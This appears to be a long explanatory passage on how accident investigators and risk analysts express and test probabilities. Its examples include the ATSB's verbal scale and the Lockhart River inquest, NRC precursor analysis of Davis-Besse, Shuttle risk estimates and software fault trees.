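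The ATSB accepts this weakness because it deliberately judges factors link by link. If investigators had to connect every factor directly to the accident, they would mostly find broken parts and crew mistakes, and would miss organisational problems whose correction could prevent many different accidents. The ATSB concedes that, for the most distant factors, investigators can say only that the accident "may" not have happened without them.

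Readers sometimes mistake a finding about one causal link for a claim about the whole chain. After the ATSB published its Lockhart River report in 2007, the head of Australia's aviation regulator refused to accept that his agency had "caused the errors on the flight deck". The ATSB had made the narrower claim that weaknesses in the regulator's oversight contributed to its failure to detect problems in the airline's safety management. Several more links connected those problems to the pilots, and each could be probable even if better oversight would probably not have prevented the crash.

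## Stating in words how sure an investigation is

The ATSB's finding about the regulator depends on the word "probably", and investigators can rarely replace that word with a calculated probability. For a stuck relay, they may have a failure rate and a laboratory test, but to explain why a pilot descended too early, they may have only some flight data, a colleague's memory of how the pilot usually flew and an expert's opinion about fatigue. No standard formula combines these, and the accident happened only once, so investigators cannot calculate a frequency.

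Words have drawbacks too. The ATSB cites research showing that people differ widely in what they mean by words such as "likely", and underestimate how much they differ. An investigating body therefore has to define its terms. Most people also prefer to give probabilities in words but receive them in numbers.

### The ATSB's scale

In early 2007 the ATSB adopted a scale from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The current version, in the ATSB's *Investigation report terminology*, is:

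| Expression | Probability that the finding is true |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | At least 99% |
| Extremely likely | At least 95% |
| Very likely | At least 90% |
| Likely, or probable | At least 66% |
| More likely than not | Above 50% |
| About as likely as not | Between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | At most 33% |
| Very unlikely | At most 10% |
| Extremely unlikely | At most 5% |
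| Exceptionally unlikely | At most 1% |

The scale has hardly changed since the ATSB explained it in 2008, though "likely" then meant more than 66% and now means at least 66%. The bands overlap, so a finding with a probability of 97% is also "likely". The ATSB treats the limits as a guide and lets investigators judge which word to use.

Engineers use some of the same words for frequency classes of future failures, but with very different meanings. An "improbable" explanation on the ATSB's scale can have a probability of one in three, whereas an "improbable" mishap on the American military scale has a probability below one in a million.

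The list omits "possible". People attach a wider range of probabilities to it than to most other expressions, and logically it covers anything above zero. An investigator who needs the word should qualify it, as in "possible though very unlikely". The ATSB also warns against "not likely", which could mean either "unlikely" or merely "below 66%".

"The most likely explanation" is missing too, because it only compares explanations. If one cause has a probability of 40% and two others have 30% each, the first is the most likely but probably not the true cause. The NTSB used this kind of wording for the short circuit on TWA Flight 800, so readers can't tell from its statement of probable cause whether the probability was above 50%.

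Investigators also should not call something "unlikely" because they know little about it. If a recording is missing, the ATSB wants the report to say that the evidence was insufficient. The ATSB lists some undecided factors under "other factors that increased risk", along with factors that probably did not contribute, so the heading alone does not mean that a factor played no part.

### From one link to the whole accident

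The ATSB applies "probably" to each link in a chain of causes, whereas courts, coroners and most other accident investigators ask whether a factor made a difference to the accident itself. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions from the same evidence. In an example from the ATSB, a shift roster tired a ship's first mate, who then made a mistake. If the link from roster to tiredness and the link from tiredness to mistake each have a probability of 67%, both pass the ATSB's test. But the chance that the roster led to the mistake is 0.67 × 0.67, or about 45%, so an investigator who required more than 50% overall would reject the roster. If the link from the mistake to the ship's grounding is also 67%, the probability for the whole chain falls to 30%. To keep a chain of three equally strong links above 50%, each link needs a probability of about 80%.

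The multiplication assumes that the links are independent. If the evidence for both comes from the mate's account, they are not independent, because both are probably real if the account is truthful and both are doubtful if it isn't. In the extreme case, where the links are either both real or both false, the probability that both are real stays at 67%. It is safer to estimate the probability of the second link assuming the first is real, and then multiply.

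The multiplication also assumes that the roster could affect the accident in only one way. If the same roster may also have left the ship without a proper lookout, and this second route independently has a 45% chance of being real, the chance that at least one route is real is 70%. The chance that a better roster would have prevented the grounding is lower, because something else might have caused it anyway.

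The ATSB's history helps explain why it accepts weaker connections to distant factors. Before 1983 its predecessor, the Bureau of Air Safety Investigation, named a single cause for each accident. After a tribunal criticised this, the bureau began to list "significant factors", but usually only those with a certain or nearly certain connection to the accident. Most of these were technical faults or pilot actions, and the reports rarely named organisational problems.

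The level of certainty required for each causal link affects how far back an investigation can go. The accident researcher Andrew Hopkins accepts a link if it is more likely than not, and has traced several industrial accidents to high-level problems. Ladkin, who developed Why-Because Analysis, requires near certainty and has rarely got beyond the immediate safeguards. The ATSB chose a threshold between the two.

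### Legal standards of proof

A standard of proof is the level of probability that a claim must reach before a court or an investigator accepts it. Judges are reluctant to express standards as percentages, but American researchers have asked people what the terms mean. The ATSB summarises their results, which the table sets beside its own threshold:

| Standard | Main use | Approximate probability |
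|---|---|---|
| Balance of probabilities | Civil cases and Australian inquests | Above 50% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Some American civil cases | About 66% |
| "Probable", as the ATSB defines it | Each link in a chain of causes | 66% or more |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal cases | 90% or higher |

The research also showed that jurors could not reliably distinguish the three legal standards from verbal definitions alone, and that numbers helped.

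Choosing a threshold means judging which mistake is worse. If a false finding does as much harm as a missed one, the threshold should be 50%. If a false finding does twice as much harm, it should be two in three, almost exactly the ATSB's 66%. But the ATSB argues that safety investigators should lean towards identifying dangers, which could justify a lower threshold. It responds that a lower threshold for each link would let in factors that many readers would consider only weakly connected to the accident. The ATSB first set the threshold at 75% and moved to 66% after the IPCC's definition became well known.

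Australian civil courts use the balance of probabilities with a qualification known as the Briginshaw principle, after a 1938 High Court case about alleged adultery. Justice Owen Dixon wrote that a court must actually be persuaded of a fact, and cannot find it through a "mere mechanical comparison of probabilities". The court should consider how serious the allegation is, how inherently unlikely the event is, and how grave the consequences of the finding would be. The more widely accepted view is that the standard stays at 50% but serious matters need better evidence, though some lawyers have understood the principle as setting a higher standard of proof for them.

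The ATSB uses an engine example to show why a percentage alone is not enough. If a manufacturing defect causes 51% of failures in a type of engine, investigators still need evidence from the next failed engine itself before concluding that it had the defect.

The principle combines two different considerations. An event's prior probability is how likely it was to begin with, and any estimate of whether it happened should include that. The severity of the consequences affects how serious a mistake would be, but has no bearing on whether the event happened.

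Even the first consideration can cause a dispute. In 2003 a South Australian coroner examined the crash of a Whyalla Airlines aircraft that had suffered two engine failures. The coroner thought the evidence overwhelmingly suggested that the failures were independent, and criticised the ATSB for dismissing this as too improbable. The ATSB replied that its own draft had described independent failures, and that it had changed its mind after further evidence and analysis. It also defended the use of statistics as normal scientific practice. Using statistics is reasonable here, since two independent engine failures on one flight should be very rare, but a rare event can still be the best explanation if the physical evidence rules out a shared cause.

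### What "probable cause" means at the NTSB

The NTSB's investigation manual defines the probable cause as the conditions or events that "most probably caused the accident to occur", but sets no percentage. In *Safety in the Skies* (2000), a review for the research organisation RAND that the ATSB quotes, Sarsfield and colleagues found that the meaning of "probable" seemed to vary with the severity of the accident and the publicity it received. The NTSB's staff and the interested parties demanded more certainty in "hotter" investigations. At times the word came to mean something like "clear and convincing", or even "beyond reasonable doubt".

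The reviewers thought this delayed investigations, because staff were trying to meet a standard that kept changing. It also makes findings hard to compare, since a probable cause in a little-noticed accident may rest on weaker evidence than a cause the NTSB declined to confirm after a famous one.

The pressure comes partly from the courts. The RAND review found that people on all sides described the NTSB's findings as a "roadmap to liability". Claimants and defendants waited many months, and sometimes several years, for them. A published percentage would make any change in the standard easier to notice, though it would not remove the pressure.

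### The Lockhart River dispute

On 7 May 2005 a Fairchild Metro 23 flying to Lockhart River in Queensland hit a hillside about 11 kilometres from the aerodrome, killing all 15 people on board. A dozen ATSB investigators worked on the case for nearly two years. Their 500-page report (ATSB, 2007) identified contributing factors involving the pilots, the operator (Transair) and the regulator, the Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA). The investigation was one of the first to use the ATSB's new method, which CASA attacked at the inquest.

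Queensland's state coroner, Barnes (2007), sets out the arguments and his own conclusions in *Inquest into the Aircraft Crash at Lockhart River*. CASA argued that a 66% threshold was too low for the findings to be reliable. It complained that the ATSB had not told readers the method was new and untested. It also said the ATSB's accident model was biased towards finding fault with organisations, which would encourage speculative attempts to link CASA to the crash.

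Barnes saw little substance in the complaint about novelty, because CASA had been free to examine the method and the findings. He also rejected the charge of bias. The lead investigator had testified that investigators using the model must consider organisational influences in every case but need not find any. The ATSB later added that it finds no organisational problem in most of its investigations, and finds a problem with regulatory oversight in relatively few.

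The coroner's standard of proof weakens CASA's complaint about the ATSB's numerical threshold. Barnes applied the balance of probabilities, so for a factor close to the crash, such as a pilot's action, the ATSB's threshold was higher than the court's. The complaint is stronger for CASA's own role, because several uncertain links separated that role from the crash.

Barnes considered it "misconceived" to think anyone could judge the causes of human behaviour as precisely as 66%. He also saw no good reason to demand the same level of certainty for every possible factor, and suggested that the ATSB follow the Briginshaw principle.

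The ATSB replied to the first objection that it had never meant the figure as a measurement. It had chosen 66% to show that "probable" lies between "more likely than not" and "certain", and it said a 50% threshold would be just as hard to apply to human behaviour. This is a good answer, but it means that the figure cannot settle a close case. The ATSB thought that lowering the threshold from 75% to 66% made little practical difference.

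On the Briginshaw principle, the ATSB replied that it already considers how unlikely an event is, and takes extra care with extreme allegations such as sabotage or suicide. It declined to go further because its findings usually have less serious consequences than a court's, since Australian law bars the use of its reports in civil and criminal proceedings and the reports don't name individuals. It also argued that requiring stronger evidence for serious matters would distort its statistics. If two crews made the same mistake and only one flight ended in deaths, the ATSB would need better evidence to list the mistake for the fatal flight. A researcher looking for trends would then undercount the mistake in the worst accidents.

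This is a strong argument for a database of safety problems. It is less reassuring for an organisation whose reputation suffers after a published finding, a harm the ATSB acknowledges.

Despite the disagreement over method, Barnes's findings about the crash were generally consistent with the ATSB's investigation, which he called thorough and competent. However, he placed primary responsibility on the captain, whereas the ATSB does not rank contributing factors or assign responsibility. Rosenkrans (2008), in *Defensible Analysis*, reports that a separate government review also found most of CASA's criticism unwarranted.

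CASA later agreed that judging each link was "clearly to be preferred" if prevention was the only aim. But it saw virtually no hope of explaining such a long chain of causes accurately in a few seconds on the radio. The ATSB proposed to state in its reports that a contributing factor is not the same as a legal cause. That may help people who read the reports, but it won't reach those who only hear the news.

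### How people read the words

A defined scale works only if readers understand the words in roughly the way the investigators do. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines the numbers that people gave for such words in earlier studies. The averages can be set beside the ATSB's definitions:

| Expression | ATSB's definition | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90% or more | 85% |
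| Probable | 66% or more | 68% |
| Unlikely | 33% or less | 20% |
| Very unlikely | 10% or less | 12% |

The average reader takes "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the ATSB's minimum for the term. The average reading of "probable" is only just above the ATSB's minimum of 66%, so many individual readers must put it below that.

The scale rightly excludes "possible". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a synthesis of 20 studies and 52 expressions, in which different groups of people broadly agreed on what most of them meant, but not on "possible". According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and understand the word for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

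Adding an adjective does not necessarily make a phrase clearer. In Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, more than 5,000 people took an online quiz that asked them to put numbers on 19 phrases and to say which of two phrases expressed the higher probability. "Realistic possibility" produced the most varied answers, although British officials define it as a 40–50% chance. Participants split almost evenly on whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more probable, and some contradicted their own numerical estimates in these comparisons. The participants chose to take the quiz, so they may not represent the public, but that is unlikely to explain why individuals contradicted themselves.

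*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* cites a 1986 experiment in which people read the same expression of probability as a higher probability when it described a common event than when it described a rare one. The failures behind a major accident are often rare, so readers of an accident report may discount "likely" when it describes an unusual combination of faults, even though the investigators have already allowed for how unusual it is.

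Negative phrases such as "it is unlikely" can also lead readers to think of reasons why an event would not happen. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025), by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, 481 British residents read forecasts containing either "it is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility". The two groups gave similar probabilities on average, 24% and 19%. But when the researchers asked them to complete the sentence with a reason, 97% of the "unlikely" group chose a reason why the event would not happen, compared with 20% of the other group. The "unlikely" group was also more likely to think that the scientist disagreed with colleagues (48% compared with 22%).

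These experiments concerned climate forecasts, so the effect on accident findings may differ. Still, an investigator who wants engineers to keep checking a doubtful part might do better to write that there is "a small probability" that it failed than that its failure is "unlikely", a word that suits explanations the investigators want readers to set aside.

### Printing the numbers

Putting numbers in the sentence works better than only publishing a scale on a separate page. In several experiments, people interpreted the words differently from the official definitions even when given them. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested 1,202 people with words, numbers or both. Numbers, with or without words, produced closer agreement with the official scale than words alone on three measures. They also helped people distinguish low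 probabilities from high ones.

Verma, Howgego and Padma describe a larger test of the IPCC's terms, with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. One group read the terms in its own language, and the other read them with numbers in brackets, as in "very likely (more than 90 per cent)". Adding the numbers brought people's interpretations closer to the IPCC's definitions.

Patients can estimate a side effect as much more likely when a medicine leaflet describes its frequency in words than when it gives the equivalent number. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* cites an experiment with 120 patients taking statins, which lower cholesterol. Patients who read that a side effect was "common" estimated its probability at 34% on average, while those who read the equivalent number estimated 8%. For "rare", the averages were 18% and 2%. These words describe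 how often something happens, so the result applies more directly to the frequency classes in a risk assessment than to findings about a past accident.

The ATSB could write "likely (66% or more)" in the finding itself. Barnes's objection to false precision would have some force against a single figure such as 73%, but much less against a range, which shows how rough the judgement is. Readers would still not know whether the probability applies to one link or to the whole chain unless the finding names both the cause and the effect, as in "the roster probably contributed to the mate's fatigue".

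## Measuring near misses and checking predictions against the record

Most equipment failures do not lead to an accident, but engineers can use fault trees to measure how close each one came. They treat the failures that happened as certain, let everything else in the model succeed or fail at its usual rate, and calculate how likely an accident was.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has measured near misses at American reactors since 1979, when it set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme on the advice of the group that had reviewed WASH-1400. Its staff screen the event reports that plants must file and analyse the worrying ones with a plant model built from event trees and fault trees. They study core damage, which is fuel damage so widespread that any escaping radioactivity could seriously affect public health.

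The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes two calculations. If an event such as a loss of grid power disturbed the plant, the analyst calculates the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance of core damage given that event and any failures that came with it. If equipment was out of action but was not needed during that time, the analyst calculates how much the outage raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.

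Bell's water heater illustrates both. With yearly tests, the relief valve has a 4.4% chance of being stuck, and the controls leave the burner on about once in ten years. If the controls left the burner on but the valve opened, the conditional probability of a burst was 4.4%. If the controls worked but someone found that the valve had been stuck all year, the chance of a burst that year was about 10% instead of 0.44%, an increase of more than nine percentage points. If the valve had been stuck for only six weeks, the increase was about one point.

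For a reactor, an increase of one in a million makes a fault a "precursor". At one in 10,000 it is an "important" precursor, and at one in 1,000 a "significant" one, which the NRC reports to Congress.

### The hole in the lid at Davis-Besse

In February 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were inspecting the nozzles that carry the control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. Leaking coolant had eaten a cavity into the lid. Over an area of about 16.5 square inches, only the stainless steel lining still held the coolant in.

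The plant's owner found two more faults that year. After a large leak, the emergency pumps first draw water from a storage tank and then recirculate the water that has collected in a sump in the containment building. Debris and substandard coatings could have blocked the sump, and debris in the water could have wrecked the high-pressure pumps.

The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) treats the three faults as present together for a year. The damaged lid made a leak far more likely:

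| Size of leak | Normal probability in a year | With the damaged lid |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.0005 | 0.17 |
| Medium | 0.00004 | 0.015 |
| Large | 0.000005 | 0.03 |

The analysts raised the probability of a blocked sump to 0.2 after a large leak. They set the failure of the high-pressure pumps after a small or medium leak to "true", as with a house event. The biggest contribution then came from this combination:

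large leak × sump blocks × pumps cannot run on what gets through = 0.026 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 0.0042

(The 0.026 is the table's 0.03 before rounding.) The next biggest was a medium leak after which the operators fail to cool the reactor quickly. The reactor then stays at high pressure, where it needs the pumps that the model treats as broken:

medium leak × slow cooling × pumps fail = 0.015 × 0.06 × 1 ≈ 0.0009

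The probabilities of all the combinations added up to 0.0062. The plant's normal risk for a year was 0.000063, so the faults had raised it by about 0.006, or one in 160. This increase is six times the threshold for a significant precursor.

The NRC also ran the model with each fault by itself:

| Faults present for one year | Increase in core damage probability |
|---|---|
| Blocked sump only | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
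| High-pressure pumps only | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Damaged lid only | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| All three | 6 × 10⁻³ |

The three separate figures add up to only a tenth of the combined one, so an inspector who graded the faults one at a time would have missed most of the risk. A bad sump hardly matters in a plant that almost never leaks, and a leak is much less dangerous when the sump is good.

### What the result depends on

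Analysts can easily set a pump to "failed" if tests show that it would not have worked. The lid was harder to model because it had held. If the analysts had set every event to its known outcome, the probability of core damage would have been zero. They instead asked experts how large the cavity might have been a year earlier and how fast it might have grown, then simulated many possible histories, including some in which the lining gave way. The final result ranged from 0.003 to 0.03 under different assumptions about the lid, and from 0.002 to 0.01 under plausible assumptions about the sump. All these values are above the one-in-1,000 threshold, so Davis-Besse's classification is much more certain than the exact probability.

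The analysts also had to decide how much credit to give for recovery. They allowed a one-in-five chance that the pumps would keep running after a large leak despite the blocked sump, which gives the 0.8 probability of failure. The NRC gave no credit for operators refilling the storage tank, because the plant had no training or analysis to support it. If it had assumed that refilling would work half the time, the figure for the main combination would have fallen from 0.0042 to 0.0021.

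Calculating risk over a shorter period gives a smaller number. The calculation covers one year, although the nozzle had probably leaked for six to eight years and the pumps had been defective since the plant opened. The NRC also ran a six-week case to compare with the decision to let the plant keep operating. This case counted only the danger that a cracked nozzle might shoot out of the lid, which increased the risk by 6 × 10⁻⁶, against 5 × 10⁻⁵ over a full year. It left out the cavity, which was the greater danger. With the cavity included, the damaged lid was 12 times as dangerous over a year as the cracked nozzles alone.

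The calculated risk depends on the plant model even for a routine failure. When an emergency diesel generator failed at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, the NRC calculated a risk increase of 1 × 10⁻⁵ for one reactor and half that for the other.

### Counts and trends

In 2024 the NRC received 165 event reports, according to Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*. Staff analysed 24 events in detail and found nine precursors, and an inspection turned up a tenth that no plant had reported. The ten years from 2015 to 2024 produced 74, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. (The NRC released its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in June 2026.)

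The overall precursor rate shows no statistically significant trend, though precursors at boiling-water reactors have become less frequent. The main exception to these favorable results is diesel generators, which accounted for 16 precursors in the last three years of the period, matching the highest three-year total on record.

Hunter takes the flat trend as a sign that oversight is working. That may be right, but at about seven precursors a year, a moderate rise or fall would be hard to tell from chance. The count is also a poor guide to the total risk, because two of the 74 events, both losses of power from the grid, accounted for about 65% of it.

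An event the NRC counts as a precursor can have a lower conditional core damage probability than one it leaves out. In March 2024 a transformer fire shut down the Waterford reactor in Louisiana, with a conditional core damage probability of 6 × 10⁻⁶. The NRC did not count it as a precursor, because for disturbances of this kind it uses a threshold specific to each plant, and Waterford's was 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. It did count a loss of grid power at the South Texas Project, which had a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁶.

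### Core melts, predicted and observed

A precursor analysis takes the first failures from experience and everything after them from the model, so it cannot show whether the model's totals are right. That requires comparing the totals with real accidents.

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a report for the NRC, collected recent estimates of core damage frequency for 61 American reactors. The plants' own probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) put it between 4 × 10⁻⁶ and 1 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. The average was about 5 × 10⁻⁵, or once in 20,000 reactor-years, which is also the final figure in WASH-1400.

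The observed frequency depends on what one counts. Most of the rows below come from studies that Siu and colleagues compare. The last two use counts from *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) and from *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's own body.

| What is counted | Accidents | Reactor-years | One accident per |
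|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling-water reactors with containments like Fukushima's | 3 | 1,900 | 630 |
| Every reactor that ever fed a grid, including early experimental ones | 11 | 14,400 | 1,300 |
| Power reactors, without the doubtful cases | 6 | 15,400 | 2,600 |
| Accidents at the top of the international severity scale | 4 | 14,500 | 3,600 |
| American light-water reactors | 1 | 3,840 | 3,840 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, each as one | 3 | 15,000 | 5,000 |
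| The same three, with more recent operating experience | 3 | 20,000 | 6,700 |

The accident rate in every row is between 3 and 32 times one in 20,000. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, and a fair comparison with a PRA's figure counts all three because the figure is per reactor. But one tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence that the figure is wrong.

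The gap could partly be bad luck. If the true frequency everywhere were one core damage accident per 20,000 reactor-years, the world would have had an average of one in its 20,000 reactor-years of operation, and the chance of three or more separate accidents would be about 8%. The chance of at least one in the United States by now would be about one in six, so one accident there is only weak evidence against the forecasts.

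Siu and colleagues object to the whole comparison because dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors as identical and unchanging. Results from American PRAs alone differ by more than a factor of ten, and plants have made many changes since Three Mile Island. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* makes a similar point about its own count of ten core melts, or one per 1,900 reactor-years. Most happened in the industry's early years, and many at experimental reactors.

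If reactors have become much safer, accidents should have become rarer. Rose and Sweeting looked for this learning effect and found little or none, depending on which list of accidents they used. But with so few accidents, their test could easily miss a real improvement. They estimate one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years. At the present rate of about 450 reactor-years a year, that means roughly one per decade worldwide. If the rate were one per 20,000 reactor-years, there would be one every 44 years.

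Benjamin and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from causes the analysts left out. The Three Mile Island accident became a core melt mainly because of poor control room instruments, which WASH-1400 had not included in its estimate. Operators at Chernobyl took harmful actions of a kind that risk analysts did not model. Only Fukushima came from a danger the analysts already knew. That leaves one accident from known causes in about 15,000 reactor-years, close to the forecast. A single accident is very little evidence, and some would say that analysts had underestimated the tsunami too. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the fault trees' estimates were roughly right for the causes they included and too low overall because they omitted others.

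### The Space Shuttle in hindsight

NASA had far fewer flights to learn from than the nuclear industry had reactor-years. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the 1986 *Challenger* accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight. Managers put it at 1 in 100,000, which would mean that NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

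Earlier rocket flights already pointed to the engineers' figure. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought careful selection and inspection might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that because the Shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

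There had also been precursors on earlier flights, when hot gas eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints. The erosion had reached a third of the depth at which a ring failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that the rings were not designed to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that nobody understood the joint. The NRC would have treated a similar fault at a reactor as a reason to calculate how close the plant had come to an accident, but NASA used the flights that survived the erosion as an argument for flying again.

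Near the end of the programme, NASA used its latest Shuttle PRA and 30 years of flight experience to work out what the risk had been all along. Benjamin and colleagues reproduce the results beside some earlier forecasts:

| Estimate | Chance of losing the Shuttle and crew on one flight |
|---|---|
| Two early analyses | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000; 1 in 35 |
| Limited PRAs after *Challenger* | 1 in 131; 1 in 234 |
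| In hindsight, first flight | 1 in 12 |
| In hindsight, early flights after that | 1 in 10 |

An earlier version of the study put the chance of tragedy at 1 in 9 for the first nine flights and 1 in 90 for the last ones, according to the newspaper Florida Today, as cited by Pearlman (2011) in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*.

Hamlin (2011) found in *Shuttle Risk Progression* that the shuttle's risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and that the big reductions followed the two accidents. The risk also rose when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank. More debris hit the orbiter, and Benjamin and colleagues report an estimate that the total risk increased by about 80%.

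The Shuttle programme's manager, John Shannon, told Florida Today that "there was no way to know at the time". He was right about the exact figure. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that even a detailed PRA just before the *Challenger* accident would have given a risk of about 1 in 50, five times too low, because it would have missed or underestimated the causes that the two accidents later exposed. That estimate would still have been 2,000 times higher than 1 in 100,000. In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding attribute much of the optimism in later Shuttle PRAs to the omission of human causes.

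The hindsight figures are estimates too, and the flight record does little to confirm them. A first loss on exactly the 25th flight has a probability of about 0.8% whether the risk is 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. The loss came later than expected at the first rate and earlier than expected at the second. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, it is nearly 800 times less likely. One accident therefore discredited the managers' figure but could not show whether the engineers' estimate or the later study's was closer.

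### Why a clean record cannot confirm one in a billion

If failures happen at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn), which drops to 5% when λn is about 3. A clean record of n hours is therefore reasonable evidence that the rate is below 3/n, but gives little indication of how far below. To support a claim that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, an airline fleet would need three billion hours without the failure. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, that takes 1,000 years. A fleet that has flown 60 million hours without the failure supports only a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, which is 50 times higher.

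New reactor designs have the same problem. Their PRAs give core damage frequencies as low as 4 × 10⁻⁸ per reactor-year. At today's rate of operation, the world's reactors would have to run for about 170,000 years without an accident to support a figure that low.

Failures are more informative than failure-free hours. If the rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour, the fleet has a 6% chance of at least one failure in its 60 million hours, and about a 1 in 600 chance of two or more. Even a short record can therefore discredit a very low estimate, though it cannot establish one.

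Engineers calculate very small failure probabilities by multiplying the larger probabilities that individual safeguards will fail, which they can test. But testing each safeguard separately cannot rule out a common cause that disables several at once.

### Ranking weaknesses

Siu and colleagues argue that a PRA does not predict anything. Seven is the most likely total when rolling two dice, but it comes up only one time in six, and rolling a different total does not prove the calculation wrong. On this view, a PRA's main use is to show which weaknesses matter and what a change would do about them. A plant cannot use a worldwide accident rate to decide whether to buy another generator or retrain its operators. In *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, Hamlin, Canga and colleagues similarly say that the purpose of NASA's model was to identify what contributed to the risk,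 and how much, so that managers could reduce it. Comparing the risk with and without a change is also less sensitive to a missing cause than estimating the total risk, because the missing cause cancels out if the change does not affect it.

The defence is partly right, but a ranking can also be badly wrong. WASH-1400 put the probability of the sump clogging at 10⁻⁶, with little explanation, and later models used 5 × 10⁻⁵. With that value, sump failure ranked only 70th in the Davis-Besse model when failures were ordered by how much the risk would rise if each were certain. Analysts had also raised the probability a hundredfold and seen no effect. A 2002 study of 69 American reactors found that debris could block sumps far more easily than had been assumed. Before any credit for recovery, this finding raised the estimated average core damage frequency about a hundredfold. In the precursor analysis,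 the blocked sump was part of the largest contribution to the risk.

Regulators use the figures as absolute numbers as well as for ranking. When a plant asks to change its equipment or procedures, the NRC treats an increase in core damage frequency of less than one in a million per reactor-year as small, though PRA results are never the sole basis for the decision. If a plant had asked to install insulation that sheds more debris, a model that treated the sump as almost certain to work would have shown almost no increase.

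## Why software is hard to give a failure probability

Risk analysts can look up a failure rate for a pump or a relay, but a computer program has no obvious equivalent because it does not wear out. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) point out that a program's faults are there from the beginning. For any given input, the program is either right or wrong.

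Software still seems to fail at random, because the world supplies the inputs in an unpredictable order. Suppose a flight control program miscalculates for one rare combination of speed, altitude and flap setting. It works perfectly until an aircraft meets that combination, so its failure rate depends on how often that happens:

failure rate = inputs per hour × probability that an input triggers a fault

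A program's failure rate can change when its inputs change, even if the code stays the same. NASA's *Software Fault Tree Analysis* describes an American air traffic control program that had been very reliable in the United States. When controllers tried to use it in Britain, it folded the map in half at the Greenwich meridian because it could not handle both east and west longitudes. A failure rate measured in America would not have predicted the program's reliability in Britain.

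Backup copies of a program don't help much, because they fail in the same way at the same time if they receive the same input. Identical relays, by contrast, usually stick at different times. In the beta-factor model, β is the fraction of a component's failures that its backups share, and for such software faults it is close to 1.

A program that works correctly for inputs of 9 and 11 may still fail for 10, so engineers can't give software a safety margin as they would a bridge, which will hold nine tonnes if it holds ten. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, add that building the same functions in hardware usually doesn't solve the problem. A sufficiently complex circuit also has design faults, which ordinary hardware failure rates don't include.

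### Tracing a hazard through the code

*Analyzing Software Safety* (Leveson and Harvey, 1983) describes software fault tree analysis, a way to look for dangerous faults without estimating their probability. The analyst assumes that the program has just done something dangerous and works backwards through its statements to see how that could have happened.

Ordonio (1993), in *An Automated Tool to Facilitate Code Translation for Software Fault Tree Analysis*, uses a short conditional statement that adjusts a heating control:

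- If the temperature is below 15 degrees, raise the setting by 5.
- Otherwise, if it is below 18 degrees, raise the setting by 1.
- Otherwise, lower the setting by 1.

Suppose that any setting above 80 is dangerous. The top event is then "the setting is above 80 after this statement", and the tree is:

- The setting ends above 80 in any one of these cases (OR gate):
  - The temperature is below 15, and the setting was already above 75
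  - The temperature is at least 15 but below 18, and the setting was already above 79
  - The temperature is 18 or more, and the setting was already above 81

The last case requires a starting value above 81, so it is impossible if the setting was safe beforehand, and the analyst can close that branch. According to *Building Safe Software* (Leveson, 1986), branches either end in a contradiction like this one or lead out of the code to the equipment and its surroundings.

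The other two cases do lead to causes outside the code. If the program repeats the statement while the temperature reading stays below 15, a setting of 20 reaches 85 after 13 rounds. An open window in winter or a sensor stuck at 10 degrees could cause this. The stuck sensor has an ordinary failure rate, so the analyst can connect this branch to the hardware fault tree. The programmer can remove the hazard by adding a line that stops the setting from going above 80.

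The analyst has found a dangerous path, the conditions that lead to it and the right place for a check, all without using a probability. Leveson doubts that it is appropriate to calculate cut set probabilities for software. An analyst could estimate how often the sensor sticks, but the line of code is missing every time the program runs.

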